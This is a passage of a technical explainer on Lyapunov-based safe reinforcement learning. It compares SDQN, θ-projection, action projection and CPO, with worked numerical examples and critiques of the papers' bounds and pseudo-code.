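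The errors also tend to make the chosen actions look safer than they are, because an agent that picks the action with the lowest estimated harm favours actions whose harm the network underestimates. Suppose four moves are equally harmful and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with mean zero and standard deviation 0.05. The harm of the move with the lowest estimate is underestimated by about 0.05 on average. *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2024) compares the predictions of a Lagrangian method that learns from a replay buffer with the average harm over 100 test runs, and reports severe underestimation. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) reports consistent underestimation during training for two other constrained learning methods,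 based on a similar comparison over 1,000 runs.

None of these tests included SDQN. Its target for Q_D averages over the baseline's actions instead of taking a minimum, so the bias does not enter the target directly. But the restricted step still favours actions whose L-value is underestimated, and the resulting policy becomes the next baseline.

Wu and colleagues point out that harm estimates have to be more accurate than reward estimates, because they are compared with a fixed threshold, while reward estimates only need to rank the actions correctly. They therefore train several harm networks and use the mean prediction plus a multiple of the standard deviation. This improved constraint satisfaction in their tests, but it also rules out some safe policies. Inaccurate harm estimates are still a problem. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li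 and Kooij, 2026) attributes constraint violations in off-policy methods to biased harm estimates and to exploration that ignores harm.

Distillation adds its own error, because its loss does not depend on how harmful an action is. Suppose the restricted step gives zero probability to an action whose L-value is 5 above the baseline's average, and the policy network gives it 1 per cent. The divergence is about 0.0035, half a per cent of its maximum. If the constraint was already tight, the executed policy breaks it by about 0.05. The same error on a harmless action would produce the same loss. Nothing enforces the constraint on the policy network in states outside the training batches.

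### The learning experiments on the grid

Chow and colleagues tested SDQN and SDPI on the 25 by 25 grid from their planning experiment, with obstacles on 30 per cent of the cells. This time they did not give the agents the transition probabilities. In the four versions of the task, the agent observed either its position or an image of the whole map, and the budget was either 1 or 5 obstacle hits per run.

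In each iteration, the agent collected one episode of 100 steps and trained on ten batches of 128 steps from the buffer. It updated the baseline every 50 iterations, or about 400 times over the 20,000 episodes shown. Neither kind of observation included the number of steps already taken, so the time left before the cut-off, which Q_T is supposed to predict, depended partly on information the network did not receive.

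The comparison included ordinary DQN, its policy-iteration counterpart DPI, and Lagrangian versions of both. The Lagrangian versions used a multiplier chosen by an extensive grid search. Learning the multiplier by gradient ascent gave similar or worse results.

| Method | Return | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| SDQN and SDPI | good, in some cases similar to DQN and DPI | policies stay safe once a safe one is found |
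| Lagrangian DQN and DPI | often lower, and very sensitive to initial conditions | more violations during training |

The safety claim for SDQN and SDPI excludes the harm the agents did before they found a safe policy. They had to find one because Chow and colleagues, to make the task harder, started all the agents from a randomised policy, although the theory and the pseudo-code require a feasible one. Chow and colleagues write that all later policies "remain safe throughout training", which is an observation about these runs. The results are also averages over 20 trials, so some policies in some trials may have exceeded the budget even where the curve is below it.

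The observation is still informative, since the worst-case bound would allow large violations. Two features of the method may explain it. A constant charge usually leaves part of the budget unused, as it did for the robot, and this slack can absorb some error. Also, every run passes through the start state, so the predictions that determine ε are based on a lot of data. When a policy's harm approaches the budget, ε shrinks and the next update becomes more cautious.

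*Lyapunov-based uncertainty-aware safe reinforcement learning* (Jeddi, Dehghani and Shafieezadeh, 2021) reports less favourable results for SDQN on the same kind of grid, with the same budgets, observations and training settings. SDQN reached a safe policy only at the end of training and violated the constraint before that. The same happened on a 16 by 16 grid with eight moving obstacles, where the agent could see only part of the map. These results do not contradict Chow and colleagues, whose claim applies only after the agent has found a safe policy, but they suggest that finding one can take most of the training. Jeddi and colleagues used SDQN as a baseline for their own method, so they had less reason to tune it. Like Mhamed and Gu, they object that a feasible starting policy is often unavailable.

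Satija and colleagues compared their method with a Lyapunov-based one on a 12 by 12 grid, where the budget allowed two visits to pits per run. Both methods used neural networks and n-step SARSA, a relative of Q-learning that evaluates the policy the agent is following. Over 20 random seeds, the Lyapunov-based agents kept to the constraint less well but earned somewhat higher returns. Both methods started from a random policy and exceeded the budget early in training. Satija and colleagues conclude that it is "impossible to be 100% safe without some knowledge", and that an agent without it has to acquire it by exploring.

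## Which premises fail with continuous problems and gradient updates

In the 2018 grid experiments, the agent chose among four moves. Most robots have continuous actions, such as steering angles or motor torques, and often learn by policy gradients. In 2018, Chow and colleagues named policy gradients as the next major extension. They made that extension in *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* and in a later version of the same work, *Safe Policy Learning for Continuous Control* (Chow, Nachum and colleagues, 2020).

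Both papers present continuous actions as the main obstacle. The 2018 algorithms pick actions by comparing Q-values, which requires solving a separate optimisation problem when actions are continuous. According to the 2020 paper, its own algorithms have "no provable safety guarantee" because they do not account for errors in the neural networks.

Continuous states and actions do not break the safety proof, since integrals can replace the sums, but continuous actions make a good policy harder to find. The proof requires the Lyapunov inequality to hold in every state the new policy can reach, the transition probabilities and the Lyapunov function L to be exact, and the agent to execute the policy it checked. It does not depend on how the agent found the policy, so a policy that satisfies all the constraints after a gradient step is as safe as the exact solution of a linear programme.

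Some obstacles hinder only the computation, while others violate a premise of the proof. Several are specific to deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), a widely used method for continuous actions.

| Obstacle | Comes from | What it blocks |
|---|---|---|
| The greedy step searches infinitely many actions | continuous actions | the computation |
| There are infinitely many constraints | continuous states | the computation, and the safety proof if the agent checks only some states |
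| The same parameters control every state | gradient updates of a network | the state-by-state computation, and the proof that costs never rise |
| The average of two safe choices may be unsafe | continuous actions and gradient updates | the computation |
| The policy cannot randomise | DDPG | the lowest cost, but not safety |
| The agent adds noise to its actions | DDPG | the safety proof |
| The critics learn from older policies' data | DDPG and other methods with a replay buffer | the safety proof |

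### Choosing among infinitely many actions

With continuous actions, the restricted greedy step in a state x becomes

minimise ∫ π(a|x) · Q(x,a) da, subject to ∫ (π(a|x) − πB(a|x)) · Q_L(x,a) da ≤ ε.

With continuous actions, the problem is still linear in π, and some optimal solution still mixes at most two actions. But π is now a probability distribution over a continuum of actions, and there is generally no formula for the minimum of a neural network or for the integrals over actions.

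Allowing only a few settings for each motor makes the set of actions finite, but it can still be very large. *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning* (Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues, 2015) points out that an arm with seven joints and three settings per joint has 3⁷ = 2,187 actions. The restricted step would then have about 2.4 million single actions and pairs as candidates in each state, compared with ten on the grid. Three settings are also too coarse for fine control, and ten per joint would give ten million actions.

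Another remedy is to choose a form for Q whose best action is easy to compute. *Continuous Deep Q-Learning with Model-based Acceleration* (2016) introduced normalised advantage functions (NAF), which make Q quadratic in the action. With costs instead of rewards, the form is

Q(x,a) = V(x) + ½ (a − μ(x))ᵀ P(x) (a − μ(x)).

A neural network outputs V, μ and P for each state. If P is positive definite, the best action is simply μ(x).

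The 2020 paper describes the 2018 algorithms as restricted to discrete actions, but the 2018 appendix does sketch a version for continuous actions based on this idea. Chow and colleagues approximate both Q and Q_L by quadratics around some action μ, and keep the entropy term with weight τ. Let G be the gradient of Q + λQ_L with respect to the action at μ, and H the matrix of its second derivatives. The solution is then a Gaussian policy with

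mean μ − H⁻¹G and covariance τH⁻¹.

The appendix prints a wrong sign here, which would give a mean of −μ − H⁻¹G.

For example, suppose the task cost is ½(a − 1)², the L-value is ½a², the baseline action is 0 and ε is 0.2. Without the entropy term, the agent would choose a = 0.63, where the L-value is exactly 0.2. With τ = 0.1, the solution has λ = 0.71 and a mean action of 0.58. The mean is lower because the random spread around it adds to the expected L-value, which can't exceed 0.2.

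According to the appendix, finding λ requires numerical integration over the actions. This takes a lot of computation when actions have several dimensions, since ten points for each of six motors means a million evaluations. Numerical integration is unnecessary if the agent uses the quadratic approximation of Q_L throughout, because the average of a quadratic under a Gaussian has a closed form. A binary search on λ is then enough, as in the discrete case.

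The quadratic shape itself is a more serious limitation. Suppose a car has to steer around an obstacle straight ahead. Its steering angle a lies between −1 (left) and 1 (right), and it hits the obstacle if a is within 0.3 of zero. Harm is high in the middle and zero on both sides, which no quadratic with a single minimum can represent. The best least-squares fit without negative curvature is a constant 0.3, so the model predicts the same harm for driving straight ahead as for steering away. If the agent allows negative curvature, H may not be positive definite, in which case the Gaussian solution does not exist. The workaround makes the greedy step computable, but the policy meets the constraint only as far as the approximation is accurate.

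### How DDPG replaces the search

Policy gradient methods avoid the search by training a second network to produce good actions. In DDPG, this network, called the actor, outputs a single action μ(x) for each state. A critic estimates Q(x,a). The algorithm repeats four steps:

1. The agent executes μ(x) plus random noise and stores the result in a replay buffer.
2. It draws a random batch from the buffer and trains the critic towards the target c(x,a) + γQ′(x′, μ′(x′)), where Q′ and μ′ are slowly changing copies of the two networks.
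3. It adjusts the actor's parameters θ to lower the critic's estimate, moving them against the batch average of ∇θ μ(x) · ∇ₐ Q(x,a), evaluated at a = μ(x).
4. It moves the parameters of each copy a small fraction β of the way towards those of the original network.

Step 3 applies the chain rule, using the critic's slope to determine how the action should change and the actor's gradient to determine how to change the parameters to produce that action change. The method builds on *Deterministic Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2014), which showed that the gradient for a deterministic policy is an expected gradient of the Q-function and can be estimated much more efficiently than the usual stochastic policy gradient.

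Suppose the delivery robot can choose any speed s from 0 (slow) to 1 (fast). At B, speed s has a task cost of 4 − 3s and leads to the hazard with probability 0.5s, so Q(B,s) = 4 − s. The slope is −1 at every speed, so DDPG raises the speed until it reaches 1. DDPG never uses the constraint cost, so a safe version needs a second critic to estimate it and some way to enforce the constraint.

With an actor, the greedy step takes little computation but does not minimise exactly. Each update follows the local gradient, so the actor may settle on an action that is only locally best. Lillicrap and colleagues note that convergence is no longer guaranteed with neural networks, although their algorithm learned more than 20 simulated control tasks. The new policy is still safe without an exact minimum, as long as it satisfies the Lyapunov constraints.

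### Satisfying infinitely many constraints

When a robot's state is continuous, there are infinitely many Lyapunov constraints, one for each state. SDQN could still compute its greedy step, because it solves a small optimisation problem separately for each state in the current batch. But a gradient step changes parameters that all states share, so the new parameters have to satisfy every constraint at once.

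Enforcing the constraints as a single condition, that the largest violation in any state must not exceed zero, still requires searching the whole state space for that violation. *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* adds that this maximum is not differentiable, which can make gradient descent unstable.

Berkenkamp and colleagues checked their stability condition on a grid of points, with a margin to cover the states between them. This method is rigorous but feasible only when the state has few dimensions. HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner in the 2020 paper by Chow and colleagues, has 18 state variables, so a grid with ten values for each would have 10¹⁸ points.

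Random checks take much less work but give weaker assurance. If the constraint holds in 1,000 states drawn independently from the new policy's visits, then with 95 per cent confidence it fails in at most about 0.3 per cent of visits. This does not limit how large the violations are. Before the new policy has run, the agent has only states that earlier policies visited.

A better solution is for the agent to correct each proposed action before taking it, so that the action satisfies the constraint in the current state. The agent then handles one constraint at a time and covers every state it reaches, which is all the proof requires. Action projection, one of the two adaptations to policy gradients, works this way but uses an approximate constraint.

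### Parameters that control every state at once

In the robot's first SPI update, the constraints allowed it to go fast every time at A and a third of the time at B. Now suppose that a single parameter θ sets the probability of going fast in both states. The expected cost and harm become

C = 8 − 4θ + 0.2θ² and D = 0.7θ − 0.1θ².

The constraint at B limits θ to one third, so the robot must also go slowly two thirds of the time at A, even though the constraint there would let it go fast every time.

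| First update | Fast at A | Fast at B | Cost | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate probabilities | always | 33% | 4.73 | 0.333 |
| Shared parameter, constraints checked at A and B | 33% | 33% | 6.69 | 0.222 |
| Shared parameter, constraint checked only at A | always | always | 4.2 | 0.6 |

The strictest state therefore removes more than half of the improvement. Further updates recover some of it. The second update raises θ to 0.486, and later ones approach 0.628, where the robot uses its whole budget at a cost of 5.57. No policy with a single shared parameter can do better within the budget.

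If the batch contains only visits to A, sharing also makes the update unsafe. The constraint at A permits θ = 1, and the robot then goes fast at B too, which raises its expected harm to 0.6. With a separate probability for each state, the same batch would have changed the policy only at A. At B, the robot would have kept its baseline behaviour, which always satisfies the constraint. Almost every update to a network also changes the policy in states the agent did not check.

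Sharing parameters between states also breaks the proof that SPI never raises the expected task cost from any state. Suppose going fast at B has a task cost of 4 instead of 1. The expected cost is then 8 − θ − 0.4θ² from A and 4 + 2θ from B. Increasing θ lowers the cost from A, the start state, but raises the cost from B. This matters less than a loss of safety, because the aim is to reduce the cost from the start state.

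A large network that takes the state as input can come much closer to choosing separately in each state, and SDQN's distillation step relies on this. The remaining differences are approximation errors, which can add up over a run.

### When the average of two safe choices is unsafe

The car facing an obstacle can steer safely at −0.5 or 0.5, but steering at their average, 0, takes it straight into the obstacle. The safe steering angles form two separate intervals, so they are not a convex set.

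Mixing action probabilities, as the partial update for SDPI does, avoids this problem. A policy that steers at −0.5 half the time and at 0.5 the other half never hits the obstacle. Averaging the parameters of two networks is riskier, because the resulting policy may steer halfway between their actions.

Gradient methods move through these intermediate policies. Suppose the car's policy is a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.1. It hits the obstacle about 2 per cent of the time with a mean of 0.5 or −0.5, and 99.7 per cent of the time with a mean of 0. An agent that passes on the right and adjusts the mean in small steps cannot switch to the left without going through policies that almost always crash. The Lyapunov constraint prevents this, so the agent stays on the right even if passing on the left would be much better for the objective. This limits the optimisation but does not affect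 the safety proof.

A related problem arises when the car can start from many positions. *Policy Bifurcation in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zou, Lyu and colleagues, 2024) studies deterministic policies whose action changes continuously with the state, as a standard neural network's output does. Its constraint is stricter than a CMDP budget because the car must never hit the obstacle. The paper proves that no continuous policy can satisfy this constraint if the start positions surround the obstacle and the goal region has no hole.

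This is because a ring of cars around the obstacle, all following the same continuous policy, can stretch and bend as the cars move but cannot break. The whole ring can only end up inside the goal region by crossing the obstacle, so at least one car must hit it. A second theorem covers problems where a continuous policy can be safe but not optimal. If the best routes pass on both sides of the obstacle, a safe continuous policy may have to send every car around the same side, which makes some routes much longer.

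Zou and colleagues tested this in a driving simulator with cars that started on the centre line and 1 centimetre to either side of it. Near the centre, the continuous policies blended steering left with steering right, so the cars drove almost straight ahead and violated constraints. A real robot moving at 0.3 metres per second under a continuous policy also failed from a central start, where it hit the obstacle, though it avoided the obstacle when it started from the sides.

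Zou and colleagues' solution is a policy network that outputs a mixture of Gaussians. The agent executes the mean of the component with the largest weight, so its action can jump from left to right when the weights change. In the robot test, this policy avoided the obstacle from every starting position tried. They acknowledge that such mixtures cannot represent every distribution.

The problem is milder in a CMDP, because its budget limits average harm. Zou and colleagues note that the dangerous starting positions make up a tiny fraction of the state space, so random tests rarely reveal them. If starting positions were spread evenly across a road 4 metres wide and the dangerous band were 2 centimetres wide, one run in 200 would crash. Many budgets would allow that crash rate, but it would be too high for an engineer who wanted to rule out collisions.

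### A policy that cannot toss a coin

The robot's optimal policy goes fast at B half the time, which a deterministic policy cannot do if slow and fast are the only options. The best feasible deterministic policy goes fast only at A and has a cost of 5 instead of 4.6. Deterministic SPI with a constant charge reaches that policy in one update and then stops, because the unspent budget of 0.2 gives a charge of only 0.1 per step and going fast at B would need an allowance of 0.55.

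This does not affect safety, because the proof covers both deterministic and random policies. With continuous actions, it may not raise the expected cost either, since an intermediate action can replace a coin toss. If the robot's cost and risk change linearly with its speed, driving at half speed at B gives the same expected cost (4.6) and expected harm (0.4) as the coin toss. If the risk at B is instead 0.5s², where s is the speed, the robot can drive at speed 0.71 there with the same expected harm, and the deterministic policy's expected cost falls to 4.10.

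Randomising helps when intermediate actions are a poor compromise. If every speed above slow carried the full risk of 0.5 at B, driving at half speed would be pointless, and the best deterministic policy would again cost 5. The same applies to passing an obstacle, where steering slightly to one side can be worse than both driving straight at low speed and turning sharply.

An agent that needs randomness can use a stochastic policy instead. Chow and colleagues used Gaussian policies in their 2020 experiments, even though they derived action projection for deterministic ones. But a Gaussian policy varies its choice around one action and cannot choose at random between just two distant ones. A deterministic policy could do this if the state included a random number, for instance by going fast at B whenever the number is below one half. The agent would then have to average the Lyapunov constraint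 over that number. If it checked each value separately with a constant charge, it could still never go fast at B.

### Noise added after the check

A deterministic policy does not explore, so DDPG adds noise to the actor's output before executing it. Lillicrap and colleagues say an advantage of off-policy learning is that exploration can be designed separately from the learning algorithm. This separation is a weakness for safety during training, because the agent executes a different policy from the one it checked.

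For small noise with mean zero and standard deviation σ in each dimension, the average L-value rises by about

½σ² × (sum of the second derivatives of Q_L along each action dimension).

Noise in the action has little effect where Q_L is nearly linear in the action. Where Q_L curves upwards, as it does beside an obstacle, noise increases the expected harm. With a curvature of 1 and a noise standard deviation of σ = 0.2, the increase is 0.02 per step, or 4 over 200 steps.

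Limits on the actions can make the effect larger. Without noise, the always-slow robot causes no harm, but it cannot drive more slowly than s = 0, so noise can only make it faster. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 raises its average speed to 0.08 and its expected harm to 0.055. Even an exact critic would not predict this harm from the start state, because DDPG's target uses the actor's noiseless action at the next state.

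DDPG's original noise is also correlated over time, so it pushes in the same direction for several steps. This makes exploration more efficient in systems with inertia. But the executed action depends on earlier noise as well as the state, and a check that averages over the noise separately in each state may not account for this dependence.

The best remedy is to correct the action after adding the noise. If every action the agent might execute in a state satisfies the Lyapunov constraint on its own, any random mixture of these actions satisfies it too, however the noise is correlated. This restores the premise that the agent executes what it checked. However, the agent can no longer balance a risky action against a safe one in the same state, as the optimal policy does at B. An agent with a stochastic policy can keep this ability by treating the noise as part of the policy and applying the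 constraint to the whole distribution, as SDQN does with its entropy term.

### Critics trained on older policies' data

Like SDQN, DDPG can learn from steps recorded under older policies, but its critic tends to be accurate in the states those policies visited, and the new policy may visit others. The 2020 paper by Chow and colleagues calls this covariate shift and attributes the weaker constraint satisfaction of its DDPG algorithms to it. The agent can still compute an update from old data, but that data undermines the premise that L is exact.

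DDPG is more sensitive to such errors than SDQN because it uses the critic's slope as well as its value. At B, the robot's expected harm is 0.5s, so the correct slope is 0.5. A critic could be within 0.01 of the correct value at speeds of 0.45 and 0.55 and still have an average slope of only 0.3 between them. If the constraint allowed harm to rise by 0.03, that slope would let the robot increase its speed by 0.1, when the safe increase is only 0.06.

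The slow copies of the networks add a delay. If β is 0.001, a copy needs about 700 updates to move halfway to a fixed new set of parameters. Lillicrap and colleagues accept slower learning in return for stability, which is usually worthwhile when estimating the task cost. A delayed estimate of harm is more dangerous, because it tends to be too low when the policy is becoming riskier.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), another common policy gradient method, avoids the mismatch with older policies by estimating its critics only from runs of the current policy. It needs more runs because it does not reuse old data, and it does not fully solve the problem, since the next policy may still visit states that the current one does not.

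Chow and colleagues propose two further safeguards in the 2020 paper. The first is to train with a smaller budget, d₀(1 − δ), so that moderate errors do not take the policy over the real budget. With a budget of 5, runs of 200 steps and δ = 0.2, the margin of 1 covers an average error of 0.005 per step. The second is that when a policy is found to be over budget, the agent stops reducing the task cost and follows the gradient that lowers expected harm. This can shorten a violation but cannot prevent one, because the agent may already have executed the unsafe policy by the time it detects the problem.

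## Two adaptations to policy gradients and what each gives up

Chow and colleagues adapt the Lyapunov constraint to policy gradients in two ways. Parameter projection (θ-projection) corrects the network's parameters once per update. Action projection (a-projection) corrects each action before the agent executes it. Both methods work with DDPG or PPO and use a linear approximation of the constraint. θ-projection also replaces the separate constraints at each state with their average.

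| | θ-projection | a-projection |
|---|---|---|
| What it corrects | the parameters, once per update | the action, at every step |
| Name with DDPG | SDDPG | SDDPG-a |
| Name with PPO | SPPO | SPPO-a |

### Correcting the parameters

Let θ_B be the parameters of the baseline policy. The new parameters θ should minimise the expected task cost, subject to the Lyapunov constraint in every state. Four approximations turn this into a problem with a closed-form solution.

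1. A surrogate replaces the expected task cost. It averages Q(x,a) over the new policy's actions in the states that the baseline visits, and adds β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two policies, a measure of how much their action probabilities differ. With a large enough β the surrogate is never below the true cost, and the two are equal at θ_B, so lowering the surrogate lowers the true cost. In practice Chow and colleagues tune β, which gives up that assurance.
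2. Write Δ = θ − θ_B for the step. The average of Q becomes linear, gᵀΔ, where g is its gradient. The KL divergence and its gradient are both zero at θ_B, so its leading term is quadratic, ½ΔᵀHΔ, where H is the matrix of second derivatives.
3. The constraint at x becomes b(x)ᵀΔ ≤ ε(x), where b(x) is the gradient of the policy's average L-value at x.
4. One average over sampled states, bᵀΔ ≤ ε, replaces the constraints at the individual states.

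The agent then has to

minimise gᵀΔ + (β/2) · ΔᵀHΔ, subject to bᵀΔ ≤ ε.

With a multiplier λ ≥ 0 on the constraint, setting the derivative to zero gives

Δ = −(1/β) · H⁻¹(g + λb).

If the step with λ = 0 already meets the constraint, the agent takes it. Otherwise λ has to make bᵀΔ equal to ε, which gives

λ = (−βε − gᵀH⁻¹b) / (bᵀH⁻¹b).

For example, suppose a policy has two parameters, with β = 1, g = (−2, −4), b = (1, 1), ε = 0.5 and H diagonal with entries 1 and 4. The unconstrained step is (2, 1), which would raise the estimated harm by 3. The formula gives λ = 2 and a step of (0, 0.5), which would raise the estimated harm by exactly 0.5.

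The pseudo-code in the 2020 paper contains two slips that would disable this correction. First, the line that should compute the gradient of the harm estimate repeats the task-cost critic. This makes b equal to g, so the formula for λ gives a negative value whenever ε is at least zero. λ is then set to zero, and the constraint has no effect. Second, the update line for DDPG omits H⁻¹. In the example, that line with a learning rate of 1 would give a step of (0, 2) and raise the estimated harm by 2, four times the limit. The pseudo-code for θ-projection also ends with an action-projection step that the main text does not mention, so following it literally would combine both methods.

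### The same constraint as CPO

Achiam, Held and colleagues had already proposed CPO, a policy gradient method for CMDPs, in *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017). Like θ-projection, CPO uses a linear objective and a linear constraint, but it sets a hard limit on the average KL divergence, while θ-projection uses a penalty.

The two constraints are identical if ε is constant. With a discount factor γ, the constant charge ε = (1−γ)(d₀ − DπB(x₀)) raises every L-value equally and drops out of the gradient, so b is just the gradient of the average of Q_D, the expected harm. Dividing bᵀΔ ≤ ε by 1−γ and rearranging gives

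DπB(x₀) + bᵀΔ/(1−γ) ≤ d₀,

which is CPO's linearised constraint. CPO uses advantages instead of Q-values. The advantage of an action is its expected harm minus the baseline's expected harm in the same state, and the subtracted part does not depend on Δ.

By the policy gradient theorem, b/(1−γ) is the gradient of the expected total harm, provided that the sampled states follow the baseline's discounted visits. The constraint is therefore a linear approximation of the original budget. It no longer contains the Lyapunov function or the separate condition at each state on which the safety proof depends. Chow and colleagues present the match as evidence that CPO, apart from its line search, belongs to their class of Lyapunov methods. One can equally say that θ-projection with a constant charge is CPO's constraint with a different derivation.

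CPO's line search shortens the proposed step until the constraint holds under a more accurate estimate. This estimate uses the new policy's actual action probabilities, which removes the error from linearising them, but it still relies on states from the baseline's runs. SPPO omits the search, partly to save computation and partly so that ordinary backpropagation can train the whole algorithm.

The size of the matrix H is another difficulty. In the HalfCheetah task, the network that outputs the mean action has 7,256 parameters, so H for that network alone has about 53 million entries. Achiam and colleagues avoid inverting H by approximating H⁻¹g and H⁻¹b with an iterative method, conjugate gradients.

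The two methods also differ when the baseline is over budget. With CPO, there may be no step within the KL limit that meets the constraint. With a KL penalty, some step always meets it unless b is zero, but that step may be so long that the linear approximation is useless. *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (2020) instead keeps every update problem solvable by using projections to enforce the constraint while it optimises the reward.

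### What CPO's bound is worth

CPO comes with a bound on the harm that the new policy can cause. If κ is the limit on the average KL divergence,

Dπ(x₀) ≤ d₀ + √(2κ) · γ · A_max / (1−γ)².

Here A_max is the new policy's expected advantage for harm, in absolute value, in the state where it is largest.

The exact change in expected harm is 1/(1−γ) times the average advantage over the states the new policy visits, but CPO's constraint uses the average over the states the baseline visits. The total difference between the two visit distributions is at most 2γ/(1−γ) times the average total variation between the policies, which the KL limit keeps at or below √(κ/2). Multiplying 2γ/(1−γ) by √(κ/2) and A_max/(1−γ) gives the extra term.

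The bound is correct but weak when γ is close to 1. Suppose harm is at most 1 per step, so the discounted total cannot exceed 1/(1−γ). With κ = 0.01, the value Achiam and colleagues used, the extra term is as follows.

| γ | Largest possible harm | Extra term | Says nothing once A_max exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 12.7 × A_max | 0.79 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 1,400 × A_max | 0.071 |
| 0.995 | 200 | 5,629 × A_max | 0.036 |

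A_max is zero if the policy does not change, so a small enough update could in principle keep the bound useful, but κ = 0.01 permits updates that are too large. Suppose γ is 0.99 and in some state the new policy moves 7 per cent of its probability, about the average change this κ permits, to an action whose expected harm is higher by 1. A_max is then 0.07 and the extra term is 98, so the bound allows almost the largest possible harm. If A_max were 0.1, keeping the extra term within 0.5, a tenth of a budget of 5, would require a KL limit nearly 80,000 times smaller.

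The CPO experiments used γ = 0.995, where the bound is even weaker. Achiam and colleagues derive an update that in theory satisfies the budget exactly, because its constraint includes a penalty for divergence. They replace it with CPO because the penalty is steep when γ is near 1, which would make the steps too small. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) extends CPO to a stricter kind of constraint. Its bound depends on γ in the same way and, according to the paper, loosens as γ approaches 1 unless the KL limit also shrinks.

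The bound also leaves out errors in estimating advantages and expected harm from runs, and these errors matter in practice. In their larger environments, Achiam and colleagues found that one common setting of the advantage estimator greatly exaggerated the size of the constraint gradient and led to unsafe steps, presumably because an exaggerated gradient makes a small correction look sufficient. The bound also assumes that the new policy meets the constraint with its actual action probabilities. The line search is meant to ensure this, so SPPO, which has no line search, does not inherit the bound.

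*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Finite-Horizon Gradient-based Estimation* (2024) bounds the excess caused by linearisation. The excess is at most half the largest curvature of the expected harm along the step, times the limit on the step's size. This bound has no explicit factor of 1/(1−γ)², but an agent rarely knows the curvature.

### What averaging loses

The delivery robot's baseline visits both states in which it has a choice. In the problem below, the baseline never reaches one of them.

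| State | Action | Task cost | Constraint cost | Next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (start) | left | 4 | 0 | end |
| A (start) | right | 1 | 0 | C |
| C | careful | 1 | 0 | end |
| C | rash | 0 | 0 | hazard |
| Hazard | none to choose | 0 | 1 | end |

The budget is 0.4 and there is no discount. The baseline goes left at A and would be careful at C. Its runs last one step and cause no harm, so the constant charge is 0.4. The Lyapunov function is 0.4 at A, 0.4 at C and 1.4 at the hazard.

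The constraint at A allows the agent to go right every time, because L is the same at C as at A. At C, if the agent is rash with probability q, the constraint requires 1.4q ≤ 0.4, so q can be at most 2/7. With both constraints, one update cuts the cost from 4 to 1.71 and raises the expected harm to 0.286.

θ-projection averages the constraint over states from the baseline's runs, and all of these are A. The constraint at C therefore has no weight. CPO's form of the constraint is no better. If p is the probability of going right, the expected harm is pq. Its slope is zero in both p and q at the baseline, so the linear approximation predicts no harm from any change.

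This is harmless as long as the update doesn't change q. If p and q are separate parameters and all the data come from the baseline, nothing increases q, because no run reaches C. But a network shares parameters between states, and a replay buffer may contain visits to C from earlier policies. The lower task cost at C favours being rash.

| First update | Right at A | Rash at C | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
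| Constraints at both A and C | always | 2/7 | 0.286 |
| Average, separate parameters, baseline data only | always | never | 0 |
| Average, one shared parameter | always | always | 1 |
| Average, replayed visits to C | always | always | 1 |

The last two rows show the worst case that the constraint permits. The example uses exact values, so neural networks did not cause the failure. Chow and colleagues write that both projections guarantee safety at every update in the absence of function approximation error. That claim is too strong for θ-projection, because linearising and averaging are enough to make the policy exceed the budget.

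Small steps reduce the problem considerably. Suppose one parameter sets both probabilities and can rise by at most 0.3 per update. It goes from 0 to 0.3 and then to 0.6, where the expected harm is 0.36. By then the agent visits C often enough for the slope to be informative, and the constraint limits the next step to 0.033, which raises the expected harm to 0.401, barely over the budget. This helps explain how CPO can stay close to its limit in practice even though its bound is so loose.

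A limit on the KL divergence restricts policy changes less reliably than a limit on each probability, because the KL divergence too is an average over visited states. If the baseline never visits C, changing the policy there does not affect the average. In a state that accounts for one visit in 1,000, an average limit of 0.01 permits a divergence of 10, which is enough to turn an action with a probability of 1 in 22,000 into a certainty.

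Averaging introduces an error because the agent weights the states by the old policy's visits. It would be harmless if the agent could use the new policy's visits, as the slack formula from the safety proof does.

CPO's linear constraint can even work in the agent's favour. For the delivery robot starting from a policy of always going slow, the constraint is 0.2p + 0.5q ≤ 0.4, where p and q are the probabilities of going fast at A and B. The best choice is p = 1 and q = 0.4, with a cost of 4.68 and an expected harm of 0.36. The separate Lyapunov constraints gave a slightly higher cost of 4.73. The linear constraint overestimates the harm here because going fast at A makes visits to B rarer. In the problem with left and right, it underestimates the harm because the risky choice at A makes visits to C more frequent.

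### Correcting the action

For a-projection, Chow and colleagues adapted the "safety layer" that *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) added to DDPG. The original layer keeps a measured quantity, such as a temperature or the distance to an obstacle, within a limit at every step. A network predicts the quantity's change over one step as a linear function of the action. If the predicted value breaks the limit, the layer replaces the action with the nearest one predicted to stay within it.

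Dalal and colleagues trained this predictor in advance on 1,000 episodes of random actions per task. These episodes could break the constraints, and ended early when they did. The layer suits physical systems where correcting one or a few actions is enough to avoid harm, but Dalal and colleagues concede that in other problems an action can have effects much later. Chow and colleagues replace the one-step prediction with the L-value, which includes all expected future harm, so the layer can enforce a budget for a whole run.

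Let a_θ be the action that the network proposes, a_B the baseline's action, and g the gradient of Q_L with respect to the action, taken at a_B. The layer chooses the action a that

minimises ((1−η)/2) · ‖a − a_θ‖² + (η/2) · ‖a − a_B‖², subject to gᵀ(a − a_B) ≤ ε.

The weight η, between 0 and 1, pulls the result towards the baseline. Up to a constant, the objective is half the squared distance from a to the mixture m = (1−η)a_θ + ηa_B. The agent therefore executes m if m meets the constraint, and otherwise the nearest action that does. Setting the derivative to zero gives a = m − λg, and substituting this into the constraint gives

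λ = (gᵀ(m − a_B) − ε) / (gᵀg),

or zero if that is negative. The minus sign in a = m − λg is essential, because g points towards greater harm. *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* prints a plus sign instead, and its version has no η. The 2020 paper corrects the sign.

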